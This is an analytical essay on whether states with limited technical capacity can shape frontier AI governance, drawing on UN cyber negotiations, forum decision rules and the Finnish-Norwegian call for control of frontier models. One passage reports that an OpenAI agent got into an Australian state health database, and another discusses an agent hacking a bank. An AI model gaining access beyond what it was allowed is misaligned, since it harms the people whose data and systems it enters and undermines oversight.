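# States with limited technical capacity in frontier AI governance: what the record of cyber negotiations shows

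## The states, the forums and what counts as influence

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, technical tests, trade controls and international agreements that affect frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models. People almost everywhere use them, and their governments have to deal with the consequences. Those governments can write rules for their own territory, refuse to buy a system, and argue in international forums. Hardly any of them can examine a frontier model closely, and none outside the United States and China can order a developer to stop training one.

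It is unclear how much influence states with limited technical capacity can have over the rules for frontier AI. The question matters most for middle-income states such as India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia, which have large populations exposed to AI and limited public means of checking it. The international forums on AI are too new to show this either way. But UN members have negotiated for more than two decades over how states should behave in cyberspace, and for several years over a cybercrime treaty. Those talks involved many of the same states and the same major powers, and have lasted long enough to offer lessons for AI.

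### Income, technical capacity and diplomatic weight

The World Bank sorts economies by national income per person. In its list for the 2026 fiscal year, the lower-middle-income band ran from $1,136 to $4,495 and the upper-middle-income band from $4,496 to $13,935. India and Kenya fall in the lower band, and Brazil and Indonesia in the upper. China is also in the upper band, which suggests that income is a poor guide to technical capacity. Technical capacity is the people, institutions, money and computing power a state needs to understand, test and regulate a technology. Diplomatic weight, which is separate from both, is how far other governments take a state's position into account when they negotiate.

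India shows how hard capacity is to measure. Oxford Insights, a consultancy that ranks governments on their readiness to use AI, put India 27th in its 2025 index, with middling marks for regulation and public-sector skill. TelecomLive's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* points out that Stanford University's index for the same year placed India among the world's top three AI ecosystems. Both rankings can be right, because Stanford counts talent, research and start-ups, and engineers at start-ups don't add to the state's ability to test a model unless the state hires them. India's diplomatic weight is in less doubt, since it hosted the 2026 AI summit.

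Kenya belongs to the same income group and ranked 65th of 195 governments in the Oxford Insights index, first in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to Channels TV. Barbados, by contrast, is a high-income country, but it has fewer than 300,000 people and seems unlikely ever to staff a laboratory for frontier models. Yet it has held the presidency of the CVF-V20, a group of climate-vulnerable states, and its prime minister, Mia Mottley, is listened to well beyond the Caribbean. In September 2025 she told the General Assembly that countries of different sizes and capacities can survive only under a rules-based system (United Nations, *Barbados Prime Minister calls for defence of rules-based world order*, 2025).

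Singapore is rich enough to pay for technical staff, and it provided the chair of the UN's main cyber talks from 2021 to 2025. But it hosts no frontier developer, so companies elsewhere design the most capable models it has to govern.

That shared position is the basis of a newer category. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. They deliberately leave income out of the definition. They count a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold taken from Californian law. France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral AI, based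 in France, and Cohere, based in Canada, train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both below the threshold.

AI middle powers and middle-income countries overlap only partly. Of the 19 countries and territories that Schwab and colleagues map alongside the European Union, only six are middle-income on the World Bank's list: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. The rest include Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On a composite score covering economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy, domestic institutions and participation in international AI governance, the sample ranges from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. Indonesia's absence may mean little, because the researchers chose partly by region and by the languages they could read. A finding about AI middle powers may rest mainly on wealthy states, so it needs checking before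 anyone applies it to Kenya.

None of these labels is fixed. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) reports that six countries, including Viet Nam, the Philippines and Jordan, moved up an income group in July 2026. Jordan moved up largely because its statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10% bigger than they had thought, a revision that presumably did not change its ability to test an AI model.

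### Why cyber talks are the comparison

Cyber security put outsiders in a similar position. A handful of states held the most advanced means of attack, everyone depended on the networks, and private companies ran much of the technology. RUSI's *UN Norms*, an analysis from a London defence institute, describes how the major powers used that advantage to keep espionage and cyberwar, the subjects that mattered most to them, largely out of the negotiations. In 2015 the talks produced 11 voluntary rules of state conduct, the cyber norms, with no agreed way to verify that anyone follows them. AI talks also began with voluntary commitments and with powerful states reluctant to discuss military uses.

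Many of the participants in the cyber and AI talks are also the same. E-International Relations' *Cyber Diplomacy and the Rise of the "Global South"* gives the usual division of states in the cyber talks: a US-led group content with existing law and non-binding norms, a Russian and Chinese group that wanted a new treaty and more state control, and swing states, or "digital deciders", not firmly attached to either. The standard examples of the third group are India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. Developing countries also speak through larger blocs. The G77, which had spoken in the cyber talks, gave its view again in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) when the UN began consultations on its AI dialogue in January 2026.

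Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, chairs the UN's permanent cyber forum and co-chairs its AI dialogue. She is only one example, but small missions have few people to spread across meetings, so one would expect some of the same people to work on both issues. The overlap extends to the specialists around the talks. The head of DiploFoundation, an organisation that has documented the cyber negotiations for years, helps lead the AI dialogue's theme on capacity-building. Capacity-building means the training, money and tools that help a state protect its systems, carry out agreed rules and take part in talks.

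The comparison between cyber and AI has limits. RUSI estimates that perhaps fifty countries have offensive cyber capabilities, while only two build most leading AI models, so states without the capability are more excluded in AI than in cyber. RUSI also argues that cyber attacks never frightened the major powers into negotiating seriously, whereas the Cuban Missile Crisis did so for nuclear weapons. Frontier AI might frighten them enough, but that would not obviously help Kenya or Brazil, because the Cold War's serious arms talks took place between the rivals and their allies, outside the UN.

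### The forums and how they decide

*OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations at the United Nations* (Gavrilovic, Grottola and colleagues, 2025) traces the security talks from 1998 to 2025, and Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* covers them into 2026. A separate committee negotiated the cybercrime treaty because the UN treats crime and international security as different subjects.

| Forum | Dates | Who takes part | Decision rule | Outcome |
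|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's resolution on information security | 1998 | All members of the General Assembly | Consensus | Subject enters the UN agenda |
| Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) | Six rounds, 2004–2021 | 15 to 25 state-appointed experts | Consensus | Reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021; two rounds without one |
| First Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) | 2019–2021 | Any member state | Consensus | Final report, March 2021 |
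| Second OEWG | 2021–2025 | Any member state | Consensus | Final report, July 2025 |
| Cybercrime treaty talks | Mandate 2019; sessions 2021–2024 | Any member state | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds | Hanoi Convention, December 2024 |
| Global Mechanism | From March 2026 | Any member state | Consensus | First plenary, July 2026 |

The expert groups and the first working group overlapped because in 2018 the General Assembly passed rival resolutions sponsored by the United States and Russia. The 2015 norms came seventeen years after Russia's first resolution, and negotiations that slow would fall far behind AI.

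Consensus at the UN means that states adopt a text without a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* stresses that this is not unanimity, since a state may dislike parts of a text and still let it through, but that there is no consensus if one member asks for a vote. For example, Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* reports that Russia voiced "deep disquiet" about how UN officials had handled López's candidacy but did not block her election.

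When states vote in the General Assembly, important questions such as peace and security or the budget need a two-thirds majority and other questions need a simple majority, according to the United Nations' *About the General Assembly*. A United Nations legal opinion specifies that both majorities count only members present and voting, so abstentions are excluded. If 150 of the 193 members vote yes or no, a simple majority takes 76 votes and a two-thirds majority takes 100. Blocking a two-thirds majority would then take 51 states, while a single state can block consensus.

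Consensus gives Barbados the same formal power to block a decision as the United States, but a small state that uses it angers governments whose aid, trade or votes it needs elsewhere. RUSI observes that the states that habitually block agreement are too large to ignore. Voting favours whoever can assemble a majority, and developing countries are numerous enough to do so. The treaty committee's rule combined the two methods. Under the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021), delegates could vote on substance only after the chair had told them that every effort to reach consensus had been exhausted, and a proposal then needed a two-thirds majority. The United Nations meeting record shows that Brazil proposed this wording as an amendment.

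Winning a vote has limited effect, however, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The cybercrime convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*. About 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, largely because governments are less likely to carry out a recommendation they voted against.

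States also disagree about which decisions need consensus. In June 2021 Russia proposed that the second working group should not require consensus on procedural matters, and most delegations disagreed. In March 2026 Russia, with Iran, China and others, insisted on consensus for choosing the heads of the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups, arguing that the job was political and not procedural. Egypt, Senegal, Nigeria and Malaysia sided with the European Union in leaving the choice to the chair. López appointed Australia and Egypt to run one group and Malaysia and the Netherlands to run the other, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute. The procedural dispute had determined who could make the appointments, and two of the four posts went to middle-income states.

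AI has newer institutions of its own. Governments and companies have met at AI summits roughly yearly since 2023, producing declarations and voluntary pledges. Government-backed AI safety institutes test advanced models and study their risks, and some cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Chip export controls, mostly American, require companies to get a licence before supplying advanced AI chips to certain buyers or countries. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts who assess the evidence on AI for governments. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325 as a forum for governments and others to discuss that evidence and compare rules, with a first session in Geneva in July 2026 and a second due in New York in May 2027.

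### Four tests of influence

Four tests measure a state's influence more exactly than its presence at negotiations does. Diplomats and commentators often call a state influential just because it was present. The examples describe invented events in Belmora, a fictional lower-middle-income country.

The lowest bar is *having a seat*, which means that a state's representatives may attend, speak and count in any decision. Suppose Belmora, an invented state, sends two diplomats to a UN working group on AI testing. They speak twice in a week, and the report comes out as it would have done without them. Seats are easy to count, but the count can easily mislead. For its first session, the Global Dialogue drew 366 expressions of interest in leading its thematic discussions, according to the United Nations' *Thematic Co-Leads for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The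 co-chairs picked four ministers, from Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago, Costa Rica and Spain. Only Gabon is middle-income on the World Bank's list, so this is a weaker showing for the developing world than it looks.

*Setting the agenda* means that a forum takes up a subject because a particular state pressed for it. The invented state of Belmora would set the agenda if it persuaded the chair to hold a session on AI models that give dangerous answers in local languages and the session took place, even if the final report repeated last year's wording. RUSI recounts a real case from the cyber talks, in which capacity-building entered the 2010 expert report because the South African expert insisted on it.

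The evidence for *changing the text* is in successive drafts. Suppose a draft says that states "may" share the results of model tests with affected governments. Belmora, a fictional state, proposes "should, within 30 days", and the final version adopts "should" but not the deadline. Drafts don't capture all of a state's influence, though, because a chair who expects an objection may leave a sentence out before anyone sees it.

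The hardest test is *changing what powerful states or companies do*. In an invented example, an American developer has never shown its safety test results to Belmora's regulator. Belmora makes disclosure a condition of government contracts, and the developer starts sending the results, which it had no other reason to do. Belmora passes this test without having influenced the wording of any UN document, so a state can pass it without passing the earlier ones. A state can also pass the first three tests and fail this one.

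Even powerful states can fail to change one another's behaviour. In 2015 the United States and China pledged not to steal commercial secrets by cyber means to benefit their companies, and G20 leaders, including those of several middle-income states, endorsed the principle. According to RUSI, the pledge collapsed within months, when Chinese entities resumed commercial espionage.

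## The case for deciding in forums open to every state

Many governments that host no frontier developer want the rules for frontier AI to come from forums that any state can join, which in practice means the UN. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the case briefly to the General Assembly on 24 September 2026, saying that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). This standard requires more than a seat in the forum but doesn't require a veto, since a state that argued its case and lost has arguably had its opportunity.

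In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, published in 2023 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Adan urged developed countries to bring the Global South (roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean) into the AI talks they host. She also accepted that rich states or great powers sometimes need to talk among themselves. Defenders of the UN have to make a stronger case, that open forums should make the decisions. Their four arguments for this rest on different facts, and some are much stronger than others.

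### A say for those affected

The moral argument is that states that bear the consequences of frontier AI should have a say in how it is governed. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a state database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Australia hosts no frontier developer and presumably had no part in deciding how the company tested that agent. Poorer states have fewer resources for responding to such incidents. Low-income countries have six cyber incident response teams, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to figures that the UN's technology envoy cites in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

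Most states have also had no part in the existing talks. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Schoemaker (2026), of the UN University, argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that closed bodies work well enough for states with something to trade. He calls them "queues" for states with nothing to offer, which get computing power and technical standards only on terms they cannot set, and he describes the result as "dependency with better access".

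Mottley's proposals show why a very small state would want common rules. In November 2026 Barbados and the UN co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that, when asked there, she agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted the power to cut off a model to be a condition of buying it. Any government can put such a clause in a contract without involving the UN, but Barbados is a tiny market, and a company could decline to sell there. If every state demanded the same clause, Barbados would not have to bargain alone.

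The principle that those affected should have a say does not by itself justify deciding in the General Assembly. American interest rates affect almost every country, but few governments ask for a vote at the Federal Reserve. Supporters need to explain how AI is different. Their best answer is probably that losing control of a frontier model could do harm that no country can insure against or reverse. Another problem is that the General Assembly gives each state one vote whatever its population, so Barbados has the same vote as India, which has well over a billion people. The principle is a much stronger argument against an arrangement that leaves out 118 countries entirely than for any particular forum.

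### Keeping rules one helped to write

Adan's argument about compliance depends on the spread of technology. As AI gets cheaper to build, countries that cannot make a dangerous system today may become able to, and any agreement will then need their cooperation. If one country fails to stop the publication of, for example, a biological design tool that helps people make weapons, everyone else's restrictions lose much of their value. Such tools need comparatively little computing power, so many countries may already be able to build them.

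Including governments early is supposed to make them more likely to stay involved, because they feel valued, and to let them object to a framing before it becomes hard to change. Adan expected trouble if the first agreements treated the spread of AI mainly as a danger, because developing countries also see it as a route to growth. Speeches at the UN three years later support her prediction. Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly that his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that he took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

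Adan's historical examples are less convincing. She suggests that the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which rich countries negotiated in the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement of 2011 both faltered because they bred mistrust among the countries left out. But France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012, so opposition within rich countries was at least much of the reason they faltered. Adan also concedes that many countries adopted ideas from the European Union's data protection law, which they had no part in writing.

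If states keep the rules they helped to write, it also follows that a text 150 governments adopt over American objections will have the least effect in the United States, where much of the frontier development happens. The United States and China are the states whose compliance matters most at present, and Donald Trump told the same General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

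### Harms and languages that developers miss

AI models train on only a fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The UN's scientific panel said in November 2026 that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Developers can easily overlook the safety problem, because they may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then test it mostly in English. If the refusals fail in a creole, its speakers are the people likely to notice.

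Language is the clearest example, but there are others. Adan points out that workers in some developing countries gather and label the data AI systems depend on, and that many of these countries have dealt with AI problems that are less common in rich countries. Their specialists therefore know things that would not come up in a meeting of frontier states.

It is less clear that this knowledge has to come through diplomats. A developer could hire speakers of Hausa or Bajan to test its models, and a laboratory in Nairobi could publish its results without a vote by states. The people who label data may have no contact with their country's ambassador in New York. Developers have little commercial reason to fix a fault that affects a small language, but a forum adds pressure, because the fault is somewhat harder to ignore when a government can raise it in front of other governments. So local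 knowledge is a good reason for states to test models and to have somewhere to report what they find, but a weaker reason for giving every state a part in each decision.

### The risk of a rival forum

Adan's last practical argument was an appeal to the self-interest of Western governments. She warned that if they shut developing countries out, others would offer those countries a place. She cited an AI study group that China had announced within BRICS, then a bloc of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. China has since gone further, leading the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 members.

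The cyber talks offer a precedent for a forum open to every state. In 2018, an American resolution renewed the small expert group, and a rival Russian resolution set up a working group that any UN member state could join. A government that had never had a seat in the expert group could get a place in the talks by supporting Russia's proposal, whatever it thought of Russia's other aims.

Still, 29 members is far short of a majority of the UN's 193, and Schoemaker describes the Shanghai organisation as a body for cooperation, not rule-making. He also observes that the states with the least leverage defend the universal forum most strongly. Speaking for the G77 and China in July, Uruguay said the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology". Those states seem to want a better UN rather than to be looking for a new patron.

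The threat to go elsewhere also works only if the government being threatened cares. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council in September against letting dialogue on AI "drift toward global governance", which suggests that the administration isn't worried about losing votes at the UN. European governments may be more receptive. Some states also have stronger leverage than their votes. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both linked AI to their critical minerals in that month's General Assembly debate, and a country that sells cobalt can use it to bargain in any forum.

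### How a small state starts a norm

Including weak states would matter little if they could not persuade others. The theory of norm entrepreneurs describes how they might. *Discourse Analysis and Small State 'Cyber Norms'* (Melby, 2016) uses a standard definition of norms as "collective expectations about proper behavior for a given identity". A norm entrepreneur tries to create such an expectation and get others to share it. *Let Them Roar* (Adamson and Homburger, 2019) applies the idea to small states in cyberspace, with Estonia and the Netherlands as its cases.

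Research on Estonia suggests how a small state can gain influence without military or economic power. The state concentrates its few specialists on a narrow subject until other governments value its advice. In an international organisation, a handful of its diplomats can then reach every member at once, and shared rules limit how much pressure a large state can put on them. Allies take its proposal into meetings it cannot attend. The proposal's wording also matters because, as Melby notes, drawing on earlier work on small states, institutions accept a new norm more readily when it builds on existing beliefs.

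To see how this might work in AI, suppose a fictional country, Belmora, tests ten models and finds that four give dangerous medical advice in its main language. It presents the results at the UN as an ordinary product safety issue, which nobody there opposes, and persuades two larger states to co-sponsor a sentence asking developers to publish safety results by language. Belmora cannot force companies to publish these results, but a company that refuses now has to explain why to customers and regulators in bigger markets.

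According to the theory, a state that tries this needs officials who know the subject and an administration able to act on what they know. Melby notes that small states find it hard to keep such people. Estonia, with about 1.3 million inhabitants, had them, along with heavy internet use, online government services and a cyber capability that other countries recognised. The Estonian and Dutch cases therefore provide little evidence about countries that are short of technical capacity, whatever their population.

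Estonia also had powerful allies in NATO. Matthew Crandall and Collin Allan's *Small States and Big Ideas* (2015) treats it as a case of a militarily aligned state building norms. India and Indonesia belong to no comparable alliance. For *A Small State Utilising its Niche Capability for Influence*, Rõigas (2015) interviewed eight officials from the Estonian side and two who had represented a large state in Estonia. He found that cyber expertise brought Estonia goodwill and extra channels to its allies. Melby conducted five interviews and found that Estonian officials thought their country was fairly effective at promoting norms. Most of the people interviewed in the two studies were judging their own side's work, so the interviews are better evidence of Estonia's reputation than of changes in other states' behavior.

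The South African expert who got capacity-building into the 2010 cyber report is probably a closer model for Kenya, since that took insistence and knowledge of one's own needs more than advanced technology. Barbados is now trying something similar in AI. It has the Bridgetown summit as a platform, and it has allies in UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Norway and Finland. Thirty-two states and the European Commission have signed an appeal by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Barbados relies largely on others, including the UN's panel, for expertise.

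The results so far are modest. The summit's call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the summit, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. He had already proposed the framework in September, so Barbados can claim only part of the credit for putting it on the agenda. His envoy described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation.

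Adamson and Homburger deal with norms "by states for states", so their account applies only partly to AI, where much of the conduct at issue is that of companies. A small state that persuades every other government in the forum may still have to rely on the American or Chinese government to act on a developer's conduct.

### Slow talks and weak wording

The main objection is that forums open to every state take years and then agree on very little. Even sympathetic writers concede much of this. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the UN's advantage is that all countries take part on formally equal terms, but that this also makes it hard to get past "the lowest common denominator". The governments asking for a say also want different things. In the September debate, Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, Argentina promised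 not to regulate pre-emptively, and India defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. A text that all three could accept might contain very little of substance.

Small groups can also produce weak wording. In *Conceptual Ambiguity of International Norms on State Behaviour in Cyberspace*, Homburger traces how the UN's small groups of cyber experts ended up with voluntary norms. The groups had struggled to discuss how international law applies, and consensus on something non-binding looked easier. They never made clear how a norm differs from a law, so states are unsure what they have accepted.

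Slowness is the more serious half of the objection, partly because supporters of open forums themselves believe that time is short. Schoemaker argues that standards "encode the assumptions of whoever writes them" and that early advantages compound, so a path can win just because it came first. A UN official makes a similar point about the Pacific islands in Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026), saying that the rules of AI are still open but won't be for long. If that is right, a process as slow as the cyber talks would produce rules only after companies and the major powers had settled the matter in practice.

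Supporters of these forums reply that even weak agreements that take a long time to reach set expectations. Once a government has accepted a text, others can quote it when that government violates it, and the next negotiation starts from that text. Schoemaker points to non-binding reviews that have changed what states do, such as the UN's regular examination of each member's human rights record and the International Monetary Fund's surveillance of its members' economies. In both cases, however, somebody checks and reports on what states do, and the cyber norms have no agreed way of doing that.

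The limited, early evidence on states' conduct is discouraging. *Transnationale Verantwortung und Normemergenz im Cyberraum* examined due diligence, the expectation that a state will not knowingly let others launch attacks from its territory. Using four short case studies and a dataset of cyber conflicts, it found hardly any sign that the norm was guiding states' behaviour in advance, and found that Russia and China in particular undermined it by acting through non-state groups. But the conflict data cover only 2014 to 2016, and the UN experts agreed their list of norms in 2015, so the data would not show the effect of a norm that takes a decade to settle.

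The cyber reports of 2021 and 2025 offer a better test of the reply. If they tightened the wording of 2015, or added commitments that developing countries had asked for, then slow talks do build on earlier results. If they mostly repeat it, the objection stands. Even better wording would prove little unless states also began to behave differently, or at least to defend their conduct by reference to the norms. The objection does not separate the effect of open membership from that of the consensus requirement. The cybercrime treaty can help to do so, because its negotiators were allowed to vote. If they produced firmer wording than the cyber security talks did, with just as many states taking part, then the consensus requirement is more to blame for weak texts than open membership is.

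## The case for starting with a small group of capable states

People who find the UN too slow for frontier AI usually want a few capable states to agree on rules first and bring in the rest later. Scholars call such talks minilateral. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that few states participate continuously in the main international work on AI. A forum open to all states may therefore depend on a small group in practice.

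### Why fewer parties might do better

In mid-September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was calling other leaders about AI. He said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). Within a week he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had published an appeal with 22 backers. That was much faster than the UN cyber talks, although signing an appeal is easier than negotiating a text. A government that expects dangerous capabilities within two or three years would gain little from a process that takes ten years.

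Some test results are also dangerous to share. If an evaluator finds a way to make a model explain how to culture a pathogen, anyone who sees the result could use the same method. It makes sense to tell the developer and a few trusted governments before telling 193 delegations. This is a reason to limit who sees the results, but not a reason to let only those governments write the rules, since a country like Brazil can vote on whether companies must test for such weaknesses without seeing the details of any.

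Few states could check compliance, either. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). If an agreement capped the size of training runs, officials in those three places would do nearly all the checking, because they can demand the companies' records. Kenya's signature would add almost nothing to compliance today, though it would add more if Adan is right that dangerous systems will become cheap enough to build almost anywhere.

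Agreement should also be easier among fewer parties. If each state had a 2% chance of blocking a text, independently of the others, ten states would reach consensus about 82% of the time and 193 states about 2% of the time. Governments often object in blocs, so the true difference is probably smaller. A group of the most capable states would also have to include the United States and China, which are among the most likely to object to each other's proposals. Even the UN's small expert groups on cyber security twice failed to agree on a report.

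### What latecomers can still change

Founding states usually agree on a text and a way of working, try them out, and then invite other states to accept both. Cooperation between AI safety institutes started when ten high-income countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). A government that joins later can see whether the rules work before it accepts them and saves the cost of negotiating, but it may have to accept or reject the text as written.

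A state that joins late has some say if the founders want something it has, such as a large market or a mineral, because it can then set terms for joining. It also has some say if the founders left important details to be decided later and give new members a full vote on them.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows how little may be left to decide for states that join later. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the convention in May 2024. Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations: five from Latin America (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), plus Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. As Schwab and colleagues point out, none was from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland. Ghana and Cameroon did not join the Council's AI committee as observers until 2025, after the text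 had opened for signature.

Argentina, Mexico and Peru are middle-income countries, and so are several of the Council's members, including Türkiye and Moldova. The negotiations therefore did not exclude countries for being middle-income. It is unclear whether any African government asked to take part.

Observers can speak in the committee but not vote. Ghana and Cameroon might still affect later guidance on how to apply the convention, but they had no chance to change its text. A state that didn't negotiate the convention can join only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it. After joining, it can propose amendments, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so Ghana could block a change much more easily than it could make one.

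The convention is a weaker test of whether small groups write better rules, because fifty-seven states is not a very small group and the convention deals with AI's effect on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not the control of frontier models. Its wording on companies is loose, since each party may either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or deal with them through "other appropriate measures".

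### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Stubb and Støre launched their appeal on 21 September 2026. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) want three things:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
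2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation".
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

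The 22 initial backers came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The income groups below follow the World Bank's list for the 2026 fiscal year.

| Income group | Backers at launch |
|---|---|
| High (15 countries) | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Anthony Albanese (Australia), Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Mark Carney (Canada), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |
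| Upper-middle (4 countries) | Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye) |
| Lower-middle (1 country) | William Ruto (Kenya) |
| None | Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |

A quarter of the countries that signed were middle-income, a higher share than in many AI initiatives, but none was from Latin America or South Asia. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed by the day after the launch. The signatories are therefore a small group, but not the group of capable states that the argument calls for. Most of them could not make an American or Chinese developer run the tests they are asking for.

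The call leaves open who would run those tests. A developer could do the mandatory testing itself and then hire an outside evaluator, but somebody has to require the testing, decide which evaluators are qualified and decide how much access is enough. The United States and China could require testing by the companies they host, and the European Union can require it for models sold in Europe. Among the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the European Union places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, so von der Leyen's signature may matter more than most of the others.

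For Kenya the important words are "access to" trusted evaluation. They could mean that a ministry in Nairobi receives a summary of tests that specialists carried out in London or Singapore, or that Kenyan specialists help choose the tests and see the results, which would give Kenya much more influence. The same doubt applies to the proposed institution, because a state that can't measure a model's capabilities has to rely on someone else to tell it that a threshold has been crossed.

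Some of the follow-up has been quick. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Two weeks later, participants at the Bridgetown summit urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the call, though the initiative was her own president's (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*). If she is right, a text that began with two governments reached a UN meeting in about two months.

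But Norway is also pursuing the subject among rich neighbours. It will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI security and international governance. Kenya and South Africa backed the call but belong to neither arrangement.

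### Pakistan's objection to pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. The call contains no explicit demand for it. Støre went further in the launch announcement (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), saying that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people stay in control.

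Two days later Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the Security Council about "a new form of gatekeeping". He said that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). But he worried that a few would set the pace while restrictions held others back, turning a safety agenda into technological exclusion. He argued that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted open forums under the UN.

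Pakistan had taken this position before. A year earlier its defence minister had told the Council that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly" (Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*). In October 2025 Pakistan told a UN briefing that states should negotiate arms control multilaterally, so that the rules give all of them equal security (Pakistan, 2025).

That briefing was about Security Council resolution 1540, which is a good precedent for those who favor starting with a small group. In 2004 the Council's 15 members, including Pakistan, obliged every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. The same route for AI would require both the United States and China to refrain from using their vetoes. Pakistan is also a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so it apparently doesn't object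 to starting small when it is one of the founders.

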